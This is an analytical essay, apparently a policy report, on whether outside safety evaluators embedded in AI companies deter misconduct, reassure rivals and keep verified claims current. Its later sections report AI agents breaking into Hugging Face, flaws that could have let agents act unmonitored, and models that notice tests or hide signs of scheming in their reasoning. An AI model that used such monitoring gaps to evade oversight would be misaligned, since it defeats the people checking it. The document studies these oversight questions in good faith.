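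The result changes if the inspector can commit to a rate in advance. With the original penalty of 40, if the inspector announces and commits to a rate of 21%, any breach leaves the developer worse off on average. The developer therefore always complies, and the inspections continue but find nothing. The inspection rate rises only from 20% to 21%, but the breach rate falls from 10% to zero. In *Audit Games*, Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013) apply this idea to organisations such as hospitals, which audit how their employees use private records. They explain that an auditor who commits to a strategy that employees can observe does better than in any equilibrium where both sides choose at once.

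A commitment to continue inspections is hard to keep because the inspector must go on paying for visits that seem pointless at the time. A legislator who reads five annual reports with no findings sees a programme that costs money and catches nobody, and cannot tell from the reports whether it is deterring violations or is unnecessary.

It therefore matters who can stop the inspections. In the model, the inspector sets the inspection rate, but under the voluntary agreements of 2026, a developer that expected to be tempted next year could let the contract run out first. A statute with a budget fixed for several years would be a much firmer commitment.

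### After the inspectors leave

Deterrence can persist for a while after inspections stop. The criminologist Lawrence Sherman called this residual deterrence in a 1990 review of 18 case studies of police crackdowns, which are sudden increases in policing against one offence or in one place. Fifteen of the crackdowns showed an initial deterrent effect. In five cases, later data showed that offending stayed down well after the police had left, and in two of those the after-effect lasted longer than the crackdown.

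Part of the explanation is that offenders can't tell straight away that the police have left. Dilmé and Garrett combine that uncertainty with the cost of starting up. A regulator that turns to a new industry has to hire specialists and learn how the industry works, so once active, it has some reason to carry on rather than stop and have to do both again later. When it convicts a firm, the others learn that it is active, and offending drops. They become less sure with each period that passes without a conviction, and eventually offending returns to its old level, which gives an idle regulator a reason to start again.

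The decay follows from Bayes' rule. If firms offend with probability a in each period, a period without a conviction multiplies their odds that the regulator is inspecting by 1 − a. Suppose firms initially put the chance of inspection at 50%, and a stays at 10%. After six periods without a conviction, they put the chance at 35%, and after fourteen it is below the 20% threshold from the earlier example. In the full model the odds fall faster over time, because firms offend more as they relax, which makes the lack of convictions stronger evidence that nobody is inspecting.

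The model fits several real cases. Dilmé and Garrett cite research in which paper mills committed fewer water pollution violations after the Environmental Protection Agency fined other mills nearby. They also discuss a six-month police crackdown in Georgetown, a district of Washington. At least a month after it ended, residents still thought they were more likely to get caught. These effects may be partly psychological, since people give too much weight to recent events. But arrests in Georgetown rose during the crackdown, so residents were right that the risk had increased.

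An AI company would not have this uncertainty, because it would know the day the evaluators left. In Dilmé and Garrett's model, when firms can see every inspection decision, offending jumps as soon as the regulator stops inspecting. If inspections are frequent, average offending is also higher than when firms see only convictions. Careful habits from 2026 would therefore need some other mechanism to survive the evaluators' departure.

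Records could deter misconduct while overseers are away. The model assumes that evidence of an offence lasts for a single period, but a developer can keep its agents' logs for years. If a team returning in 2030 could read what agents had done in 2029, a manager in 2029 would have to take that into account. This works only if the company has a duty to keep the logs and somebody is likely to come back. Coming back has a start-up cost, because the team has to learn the company's systems again. In the model, a higher start-up cost makes the after-effect of a conviction last longer, but it also raises offending once the effect has worn off, because the regulator needs a stronger reason to start.

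Police crackdowns also provide an argument against permanent presence. In most of the longer crackdowns that Sherman reviewed, the deterrent effect began to fade after a short time, sometimes while the police were still there. He proposed short crackdowns that move from place to place, so that several places at once benefit from the deterrence that remains after the police leave. In *Sweet Spots of Residual Deterrence*, Barnes, Williams and colleagues tested a version of this by randomly reassigning patrols among 15 crime hot spots every day for 248 days. Residual deterrence was greatest when the police stayed away for four days after a patrol. That interval can't be translated into one for AI laboratories, but the experiment suggests that inspectors can sometimes achieve more by visiting intermittently than by staying permanently.

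### Watched and unwatched days

Models are based on the assumption that people respond to the chance of detection. The best evidence for this comes from settings where researchers could measure behaviour when the inspector was absent, which is usually difficult.

To save money, the EPA lets many monitoring sites sample particulate air pollution only one day in six, and it publishes the dates before the year begins. Using satellite readings from 2001 to 2013, Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, found that pollution near 1,193 of these sites was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. Hardly anything else runs on a six-day cycle, so the comparison has unusually few confounders.

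Zou also checked places where no gap should appear, and found none at sites that sampled every day. When 490 of the one-day-in-six sites closed, the gap there disappeared, mainly because pollution rose on the days that had been monitored. More than 800 other sites mostly followed the same calendar but measured pollutants with no regulatory limit, and they showed no gap either. Monitoring apparently changed pollution only where a bad reading had consequences. For particulates, these could include stricter rules for local factories and a loss of federal highway money.

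The gap also varied widely around the average. It was over 7% after a month in which pollution had exceeded the annual limit, but undetectable in places far below the limit. Local governments seem to have contributed, because they were about 10% more likely on monitored days to issue a public warning, which asks residents to drive less and save energy.

The finding about timetables probably applies to AI too. A developer that knows evaluators will examine its agents in the first week of March can run them under tighter controls that week. But the 1.6% figure is a poor guide to the size of the effect, because it is an average over hundreds of counties, most of which had little reason to behave differently when monitored, whereas advanced AI comes from a handful of companies under heavy commercial pressure. If the pattern near the limit is a guide, the developer with the most reason to behave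 better during evaluations will be one about to cross a threshold in its own safety policy. An inspector can prevent much of this behavior by publishing how often it inspects but keeping the dates secret.

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, inspects them without warning. It visits every 18 to 36 months, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital patient mortality drops during Joint Commission surveys, study finds*. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted in the week of a visit with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. The study covered 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The upside of surprise Joint Commission surveys*. Of patients admitted during inspections, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those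 admitted in the other weeks.

Mortality fell most at major teaching hospitals, from 6.41% to 5.93%. After adjustment, the difference was 0.38 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.74), so the true effect could be large or close to zero. Healthcare Dive reported an estimate that the same vigilance all year at large teaching hospitals could prevent 3,600 deaths, if staff could keep it up. The comparison included the weeks just after the visits, when mortality was higher again, so it seems more likely that staff made a special effort during the visits and then relaxed. For AI companies, this is better evidence for surprise visits than for evaluators who are on site every day.

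The evidence from workplace safety is closer to an experiment, because California's safety agency randomly selected some employers in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury claim costs. The inspectors could fine employers and order them to fix hazards, so these reductions reflect both deterrence and repairs. An embedded evaluator also deters unsafe practices and gets problems fixed, but can't fine anybody.

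Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran an experiment on 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. A village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Before building started, Olken told a random selection of villages that they were certain to be audited. Engineers later dug samples out of the finished roads and checked local prices and wages to estimate what each road had cost. The gap between this estimate and the spending in the village's accounts was the missing money, which averaged 24% of spending. Making an audit certain reduced the missing share by about eight percentage points.

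Almost 20% was still missing in the audited villages. Audits there were certain to happen, but they mostly found faults in procedure rather than proof of theft, so penalties remained uncertain. Village officials also shifted to another way of benefiting, giving more of the project's jobs to their relatives. A similar shift could happen at an AI company. If evaluators may examine only one training run, staff know that nobody from outside is watching the others, and are likely to take any shortcuts there.

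### What a voluntary evaluator can threaten

The evaluators now inside AI companies can't fine them, stop a release or start a prosecution, so F in the model may be small. If a developer's net loss from being caught were only a quarter of its gain from an unnoticed breach, the threshold in the table would be 80%, and no team of six could catch four breaches in five at a company that size. If the harm from a bad report were smaller than the gain from the breach, the developer would come out ahead even when caught, and no amount of inspection would deter it. Redactions lower the penalty further when they remove the findings most embarrassing to the company.

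The Indonesian villages are the best reply to this objection. Prosecutions of village officials were rare there too, but the auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, and officials who had stolen money often had to return it publicly. Apparently that was enough to change behaviour. However, those officials had to keep living among the people they had cheated, whereas an AI executive who gets a bad report faces a few days of news coverage, read mostly by strangers. Publicity will deter a company more if its customers, investors or staff would leave over a bad report, and less if all its rivals have equally bad reports, which is quite possible in an industry this small.

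Evaluators' findings can also matter because somebody else acts on them. *Informed Enforcement*, a study of real-time air pollution monitors in China, found that introducing the monitors led officials to take more action against local firms and to choose their targets better, and pollution fell. This suggests that it matters who receives an evaluator's report, as well as who writes it. Some authorities are already interested, as California's lawsuit against OpenAI and the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry show, but nobody knows whether they will be in 2029. If a law attached a real penalty to what evaluators found, a much lower rate of detection would be enough to deter developers.

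Heavy penalties have drawbacks. Blocki and colleagues' model treats punishing people as a loss to the employer, because a fearful workplace is less productive. An engineer who expects a finding to cost the company a fortune may also stop mentioning odd log entries to an evaluator over lunch, so raising the penalty could lower the chance of detection. And a government that sees its leading AI company as a national asset may not want to punish it severely, which the company will know.

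### Who else might notice

The argument also assumes that outside evaluators make detection more likely. A developer's own auditors may find a breach, an employee may go to a journalist, and a break-in at another company will usually be discovered anyway. The evaluators add to deterrence only if they raise the total chance of detection above the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 20%, these other sources would expose 12% of breaches, and evaluators, working independently, would also expose 12%. Together they would expose about 23%, which is enough to deter a breach, but the other sources alone would fall short. If the other sources already exposed 30%, removing the evaluators wouldn't change the developer's decision. Strong protection for whistleblowers could therefore replace some outside presence. That would require a good estimate of how often employees speak up, which is hard to get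 because breaches that nobody reports are missing from the data.

### Mistakes that nobody chose

Critics of deterrence can fairly object that it treats engineering problems as crimes, since much of the danger at AI companies comes from accidents. Nobody at OpenAI decided that its agents should attack Hugging Face, and no penalty can deter a manager from allowing something they didn't foresee.

They are right about the accident itself, but somebody decided how much to spend on containment, how many people should read the logs and how long to test the restrictions before starting, and people can take more or less care over those decisions. The hospital figures are relevant because doctors gain nothing when a patient dies. Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny* reports the researchers' explanation that staff improve the general quality of care when they know someone is observing them. One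 of the researchers, Anupam Jena, suggested that interruptions are a frequent problem and that fewer distractions could help patients. The mortality data alone can't confirm this interpretation, but if it is correct, the presence of observers can reduce carelessness as well as cheating.

The deterrent effect of outside evaluators won't help with mistakes that come from ignorance. An engineer who pays closer attention because evaluators are present still won't spot a kind of failure that nobody has thought of. Evaluators may reduce that risk by bringing knowledge the company lacks, as METR's red-teamer did at Anthropic. But that benefit comes from their expertise, and the company could get it equally well by hiring them as consultants.

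### Control and goodwill

Scrutiny can also make people less willing to do more than the minimum. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, gave one participant in each pair 120 points, some of which that person could pass to the other, who received double the amount. The other participant first chose whether to require a minimum transfer. When that minimum was 10 points, people gave 23 on average if their partner left them free and 17.5 if their partner imposed it. Many of those who had the minimum imposed on them seem to have taken it as a sign of distrust and given less in response.

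AI companies employ many people who care about safety for its own sake, and they could react in the same way. A team that used to investigate anything strange might investigate only what the evaluators ask about. The loss would be hard to see, because compliance with the written policy would look as good as before.

Several points weaken this objection. In the same experiment, a minimum of 20 points left average giving almost unchanged, so the damage came mostly from controls too weak to secure much. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the experiment with new groups and again found that control reduced goodwill, but usually not by enough to cancel its benefits. The participants were also students playing for small sums with a partner who had personally chosen to distrust them, whereas a law that places evaluators in every large developer doesn't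 single out any one of them for distrust. Within a company, the people who care most about safety may welcome an outsider who can support them when a product team wants to move faster.

The risk is greater when evaluators are there because someone suspects a particular company, or when they check trivial things. An evaluator who makes an engineer fill in a daily form that nobody reads will lose goodwill and won't find any problems.

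### How much presence deterrence can justify

Deterrence alone would often justify less than a permanent team. Evaluators might achieve a 20% chance of detecting a breach with a few weeks' work a year if they could arrive without notice, choose any project and read its logs back to the previous visit. They would need secure funding and a right of entry that the company couldn't withdraw. Permanent evaluators know better where to look, so they are more likely to recognise a breach, but they are also more predictable unless they can choose freely what to examine.

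There is also a case for reducing the rate over time. Works in Progress' *How the war on drunk driving was won* argues that deterrence can lead most people to think an offence wrong and avoid it without calculating the odds of being caught. The police can then concentrate on the few who still offend. AI engineers might similarly come to regard running an agent without proper containment as disgraceful, as most drivers now regard drunk driving. Evaluators could then spend less time at the developers where that attitude had taken hold and more at the others.

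Under such a norm, developers would behave well even where evaluators had stopped watching, and somebody would have to check that they did. American air monitoring isn't an encouraging precedent. At sites that stayed open, pollution remained lower on monitored days than on unmonitored days throughout the years Zou compared. Where a monitor closed, pollution on the old monitoring days went back up.

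## Presence as reassurance to rivals, governments and the public

Some developers would keep to their safeguards even if nobody were watching. Such a company doesn't need evaluators inside it as a deterrent, but its rivals, its government and its customers can't tell it apart from a company that is careful only when observed. Evaluators may still be worth keeping there because their presence lets these outsiders believe that the company is following its safeguards.

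Deterrence changes what the developer does, verification establishes whether a claim is true, and reassurance changes what third parties believe. An evaluator who confirms in a confidential report that a safeguard works has verified it without reassuring anyone outside the company. METR's October assessment of Anthropic was partly like this, because the company's redactions meant that readers had to trust METR on much of it. Reassurance also happens without much verification, as when a famous auditor reassures many people after examining very little.

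### What each audience needs to believe

A rival developer needs to believe that a company is keeping to its announced limits and will still be doing so next quarter. If the rival stopped believing this, it would probably speed up its own work and cut its testing.

The developer's own government needs to believe that the company can manage the risk without new laws, or that it is obeying existing ones. Otherwise the government could legislate, sue or try to block a release, and California has already sued. A foreign government worries more about falling behind. According to The Indian Express, Amodei hopes Washington and Beijing might eventually agree on a "speed limit" for AI systems that improve their successors, but he thinks a full global pause is unlikely because compliance would be so hard to verify. Evaluators that an American company chose for itself would presumably do little to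 reassure Beijing.

Most people will never read an evaluator's report, but they need to believe that someone competent, with nothing to gain from a good result, is checking. If they stopped believing this, they might avoid the products or vote for much harsher rules. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gave "foster trust" as one aim of inviting outside experts. When OpenAI announced its embedded assessments a year later, it said, as ITPro reported, that public reporting could give people "a clearer view" of how laboratories manage risk.

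Once alarm fades, the public and governments will lose interest in whether evaluators are present, because they will no longer need reassurance. Rival developers will still care, because much of their fear is of one another. The case for keeping evaluators as reassurance through a quiet period therefore rests mostly on their value to those developers.

### Two developers deciding whether to pace

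Amodei uses "pacing" to mean slowing the improvement of AI models enough for safety work to keep up. Suppose two developers each choose between pacing and racing, with these invented payoffs:

| | The rival paces | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Payoff from pacing** | 10 | 0 |
| **Payoff from racing** | 7 | 4 |

Two rival developers do best if both pace, which is worth 10 to each. A developer that paces alone loses its market and gets nothing. Racing is worth 7 if the rival paces and 4 if the rival also races. If a developer thinks its rival will pace with probability p, pacing is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 7p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 3p. Pacing is better only when p is above 4/7, or about 57%.

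Suppose evaluators work inside both companies, and each developer puts the chance that the other will pace at 80%. Pacing then has an expected payoff of 8 and racing 6.4, so both pace and get 10. If the evaluators leave and each developer's estimate falls to 50%, the expected payoffs become 5 for pacing and 5.5 for racing, so both race and get 4. Each company would still prefer that both paced, and neither has become greedier or more reckless.

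Outside evaluators at one AI company matter mainly to its rival. A team at Anthropic gives OpenAI evidence about Anthropic, and that makes OpenAI more willing to pace its own development, as Anthropic wants. Even a developer that finds evaluators a nuisance therefore has a selfish reason to host ones its rival believes.

Amodei makes a similar argument without the arithmetic. He calls embedded evaluators the key step for the "verifiability" of any commitment to pace. The Indian Express quotes him as saying that companies should set standards together while legislation is pending, and that this will go better with "permanent embedded evaluators". Permanence matters in the game because a developer deciding whether to pace for the next two years needs to know what its rival will do throughout that time, and a team that leaves after four months can provide little information about the remaining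 twenty.

Pacing is harder with more companies. If a developer had four rivals, each independently 80% likely to pace, the chance that all four would is only 41%. To raise that chance to 57%, the developer would need to be about 87% confident in each rival. A single company that refuses to host evaluators could therefore undermine the arrangement for the others, as could a Chinese laboratory that American evaluators can't enter. Amodei says that American companies should not slow down alone if Chinese ones are free to carry on.

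The result also depends on how bad racing looks:

| Payoff if both race | Payoff from racing alone | Belief needed for pacing to be best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 25% |
| 4 | 7 | 57% |
| 7 | 7 | 70% |
| 4 | 9 | 80% |
| 4 | 12 | No belief is high enough |

When people are frightened of AI, a race looks terrible, and developers need only a little trust in each other to hold back. As perceived risk falls, racing looks more attractive and they need more trust. Pacing could therefore depend most on evaluators during a calm period, at least if the hazard is unchanged and developers merely feel safer. If the hazard really has fallen, each company loses half as much from a race (3 instead of 6), so there is less to protect.

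The last row is a serious problem for Amodei's argument. If a developer thinks winning alone is worth more than pacing together, it will race even if it is sure its rival would pace. Reassurance from evaluators won't persuade that developer to cooperate, and only penalties or a law would help. It is hard to know from outside whether AI companies see the prize that way, but some of their executives have talked about advanced AI in terms that suggest it is worth more than 12.

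### When hosting evaluators says something about a developer

A rival has no reason to trust a developer more for doing something a careless developer would do just as readily. Hosting evaluators is therefore informative only if it has greater downsides for a careless developer than for a careful one. Both give up office space and staff time and run some risk of leaks, but the careless one also risks evaluators discovering its carelessness.

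International relations scholars have studied this problem for decades, because two states that do not want to attack each other may still arm out of mutual fear. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. In his model, a benign state would rather cooperate with a cooperative partner than exploit it, while a hostile state would rather exploit it. Both kinds lose the same amount if the other side cheats, but a hostile state that cooperates also gives up the gain from exploiting a cooperative partner, so it needs a stronger reason to cooperate.

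The model has two rounds, with more at stake in the second. If the stakes in the first round are trivial, hostile states also cooperate, to gain a partner's trust and exploit it later. If they are vital, even benign states are afraid to cooperate. At stakes between these extremes, benign states cooperate and hostile ones don't, so cooperation is a believable sign that a state is benign.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a developer thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful, and so to pace, or careless, and so to race. If 90% of careful developers but only 30% of careless ones would accept a permanent team of evaluators with full access, seeing the rival accept raises the probability that it is careful from 50% to 75%. A six-week pilot with a list of approved documents is much easier to accept. If 95% of careful developers and 85% of careless ones would agree to it,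 the probability rises only to 53%, which is below the 57% needed for pacing.

If a law requires every developer to host evaluators, hosting them no longer signals that a developer is careful, because careless developers host them too. The evaluators' findings can replace that signal, so this is a weak argument against such a law. If careful developers always got a clean report and careless ones got one a fifth of the time, a clean report would raise the probability that a developer is careful from 50% to 83%. Under such a law, though, reassurance depends entirely on the quality of the evaluators' work.

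In September 2026, even a careless company had good reason to announce embedded evaluators, because the Hugging Face breach was still in the news. Renewing the arrangement in 2029, with no recent incident, would win little praise and expose just as many secrets, so rivals could treat it as stronger evidence that the company was careful. If the company ended the arrangement, it might be saving money or it might have something planned, and a rival that couldn't tell which would probably assume the worse.

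In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates. Each game paired two strangers and gave each either benign or hostile payoffs. Players knew their own payoffs and the probability that the other player's were benign, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. The first-round stakes ranged from a fifth of the second-round stakes to twice as much.

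As Kydd predicted, a cooperative first move was better evidence that a player was benign when the stakes were higher. At the lowest stakes, benign players made fewer than 60% of these moves, so the evidence was weak. At the highest stakes, they made nearly 85%. Pairs of benign players were most likely to end up cooperating when the stakes were in the middle.

But cooperation was much rarer than the model predicts. Kydd argues that benign states can always reassure each other, however little they trust each other at first, if they choose the right stakes. In the experiment, benign pairs who began with low trust failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time at intermediate stakes. People who started out suspicious often stayed that way after seeing evidence that should have persuaded them.

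For AI developers, this suggests that trust is easier to keep than to rebuild. If evaluators left during a calm period and came back after a scare, their return might not restore the lost trust. But students playing a stranger for a few dollars at most are a poor stand-in for executives who have known each other for years. Executives could find trust easier to rebuild because they have more information about their rivals, or harder because some of them have long-standing grudges.

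### Audits that comfort people and check little

Reassurance is dangerous when it is unfounded. A government that wrongly believes evaluators have a company under control may put off a law it needs, and a rival may make sacrifices for a partner that is cheating.

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, made the best-known version of this criticism in his pamphlet *The Audit Explosion* (1994) and later in his book *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*. He argued that auditors increasingly check an organisation's internal controls and seldom check the work those controls are meant to govern. An audit can then become a ritual in which everyone completes the right documents and the public is reassured, but nobody learns whether the work is any good.

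Power wrote in The Independent that audits, "often very demanding ones", are needed because without strict external oversight there are strong tendencies towards fraud and waste. He objected that Britain had extended a narrow kind of audit too far and let it displace other forms of accountability, including local and face-to-face ones. By that standard, the annual audit in Illinois is more worrying than a resident evaluator, because an auditor could confirm that a developer follows its published framework without learning whether the framework makes anyone safer. An evaluator who can walk over to an engineer's desk is closer to what Power wanted, though a resident team can also settle into routine.

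The Indian state of Gujarat provides unusually good evidence of how an audit system can go wrong. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that they choose and pay. The rules looked strict because auditors needed certificates, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports.

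Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants. About half continued as before. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of taking proper measurements.
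- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random 20% of the readings, without warning.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant as within the limit. The figures for airborne particulates were worse. Auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, but the engineers measured again and found that 59% were. Auditors placed 73% of readings in a narrow band just below the limit, where the engineers found only 19%. Many auditors probably skipped some measurements, since plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that cost around 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile plant.

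The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants reduced it most. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more honestly where the researchers had assigned and paid them. This is strong evidence that the false reports were due more to the auditors' incentives than to their character.

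The compliance figures also show that the old audits should have given little reassurance. If auditors never reported a compliant reading as over the limit, a clean report under the old system raised the chance that the reading was within the limit from 56% to 66%. Under the reformed system, a clean report raised that chance from about 62% to 92%.

The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so nobody can say how much each contributed, and the experiment does not prove that developers must not pay evaluators directly. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the findings may not carry over to other sectors. AI evaluators differ from these auditors in some encouraging ways. Most are nonprofits whose staff care about the risks, and they would lose their reputation if they sold clean reports. But their judgments are harder to check than a factory's emissions, which can be measured again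 with the same instrument. Two competent teams may reasonably disagree about whether an AI model is trying to deceive its developer.

In Gujarat, regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, and the regulator barely read the reports. False reassurance works mainly on people who don't know how an audit is done. For AI, those people would be the public and most legislators, but probably not the engineers at a rival company.

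### What evaluators may see and publish

Whether the presence of embedded evaluators should reassure anyone depends on terms that companies and evaluators were still disputing in late 2026, including who would control publication. In September, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's position seemed to have softened.

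The companies said they feared that evaluators could take trade secrets to competitors, which is plausible for companies whose main assets are ideas that are easy to carry away. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions and decided what to publish. It said it kept a right to approve reports only from new firms, while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over the full text of reports, that it redacts confidential information, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

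OpenAI's earlier practice had been stricter in at least one case. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it noted that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required "review and approval" of the post. Legal review clearly helps protect secrets, but it is harder to see why a communications team needs to approve a safety evaluation.

Evaluators may also censor themselves. METR and Redwood Research said they had changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report on the Hugging Face breach after feedback from OpenAI, but had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced what they wrote and redacted. An evaluator that takes no money from a company can therefore still depend on it for access. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation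 company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know this privileged access "comes at a cost".

OpenAI's November pilot also started an argument over whom assessors may interview. According to NPR, Apollo Research may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees show evaluators their blind spots, and complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that in many cases OpenAI also approves individual members of the evaluation teams.

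Employees also have to feel safe talking to outside evaluators. In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three people who, it said, had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. But Balesni said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If that is true, evaluators will hear less from them, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

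Money is the remaining source of conflicts of interest. Anthropic pays for Faculty's work and runs a joint business group with Faculty's parent, Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, as Tom's Guide reported. Anthropic was discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds. That would remove one conflict of interest, but the evaluators would depend on donors who may lose interest during a quiet period.

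The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that more than 200 researchers have signed, lists five conditions for credible evaluation:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. The company does not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings.
- Several organisations with different expertise work at each company and can say where their conclusions differ.
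- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company has a limited time to ask for redactions, and only to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
- The company does not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding is secure enough to survive such conclusions.
- Evaluators have the same access as the company's own highly privileged staff, including private conversations with employees, except where customers' or other third parties' data needs protection.

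Accenture's other business with Anthropic seems to conflict with the condition on commercial ties, and OpenAI's list of approved employees doesn't fully meet the condition on access. Surprisingly, the letter doesn't specify how long evaluators should stay, even though the easiest way for a company to punish an evaluator on a four-month contract is to let the contract expire, without ever having to admit that it was retaliating.

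By Kydd's reasoning, a rival learns little when a developer redacts the architecture of its models, because a careful developer has as much reason to hide it as a careless one. Choosing which employees may talk, or approving the text of a report, helps a developer with something to hide much more than it helps a careful one. Those restrictions damage reassurance most, and a careful developer should be the most willing to give them up.

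Reuters reported that the companies, to protect their secrets, had discussed barring evaluators at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This could unintentionally weaken rivals' trust in reports about each other. OpenAI has more reason to believe a report on Anthropic if it comes from people whose work it has seen in its own offices, and METR now has agreements with both companies. With so few qualified organisations, separate teams within one organisation might protect the secrets with less harm.

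### Whether visible inspectors keep alarm alive

Some people would argue that permanent evaluators prevent the calm they are supposed to provide. Members of the public who hear that a company needs resident inspectors may reasonably conclude that its product is dangerous. Evaluators also publish reports, and journalists pick out the frightening parts. An organisation that exists to look for risks also has some interest in people staying worried about them.

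The events of 2026 give this some support. NPR reported that the work of outside evaluators had raised public awareness of AI's dangers, and that a recent report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research had worried people in the field. Such a report could even start the race that reassurance is meant to prevent, if it led a competitor to conclude that Anthropic was pulling ahead.

In these cases, though, people reacted to what evaluators had found, which isn't evidence that the mere presence of evaluators alarms them. METR's first embedded pilot at Anthropic in March caused no comparable alarm, although few people knew about it. The big rise in alarm came in July, after agents had broken into Hugging Face, and most of the embedded teams arrived later in response.

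Experience in older industries suggests that people get used to inspectors. Shoppers don't usually take the presence of an inspector at a meat plant as a warning about the meat. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, the regulator wasn't worried enough even with two resident inspectors on site. People probably get used to inspectors only when every company routinely has them, since sending a team into one developer after a scandal singles that developer out.

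A survey experiment could separate the two effects by giving all respondents the same account of a company's safety record and telling a random half that evaluators work inside the company. If that half were more frightened, the objection would be right that the evaluators' presence itself causes fear. The extra fear would be mistaken if the hazard had fallen, and evaluators who kept people anxious would then do real harm and might encourage bad laws. If the hazard had not fallen, the evaluators would be correcting a mistaken sense of safety. The fear could also help in the pacing game, where a developer that still fears a race needs less trust in its rival before it will slow down.

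## Continued verification of claims that go out of date

A rival or a government can rely on an evaluator's finding about a company only while the finding remains accurate, which may not be long. On 22 October 2026, METR and Redwood Research reported on a test of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, separate from their investigation of the Hugging Face breach. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. The test ran from 21 July to 11 August but covered only versions of the system in place on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding the system at the time. OpenAI says it has since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. The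 findings therefore described a system as it was three months earlier, and readers couldn't tell whether the current one still had the same faults.

Verification can justify keeping outsiders at a company even if nobody there is tempted to cheat and no rival is worried, as long as someone needs the answer to a question and that answer is likely to change.

### What makes a finding expire

Some claims are about a single model, for example that it doesn't try to get round its controls. A test in March can support that claim only for the March version. By June the developer may have trained the model further or connected it to new tools, so its staff may be using a version nobody has tested. Behaviour can change a lot even within one training run. Charnock and colleagues cite measurements of OpenAI's o3 model in which remarks about being in a test rose from 2% to over 20% during one phase of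 training. They also cite evidence that signs of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal its developer didn't intend, can increase during training and then disappear from view as the model learns to word its reasoning innocently. A test of the finished model could miss signs that were visible earlier in training.

Other claims are commitments about conduct. A developer might promise that agents will work only in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, unless a senior engineer approves an exception. An evaluator who confirms that the developer is keeping this promise knows little about whether it will still be doing so a few days later. The engineer may leave, and a successor under more pressure may approve exceptions more freely, even if no one decides to abandon the rule. Anthropic runs only some of its internal agents in sandboxes, as Charnock and colleagues note, so the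 safety of that policy depends on decisions its staff make every week.

Completeness is the claim that the developer has left out nothing relevant, such as another training run, a group of unmonitored agents or an incident. It is much harder to verify, because an evaluator who finds no problems in ten training runs still can't vouch for an eleventh they never heard of. Even a complete disclosure becomes incomplete as soon as the developer starts something new and doesn't mention it.

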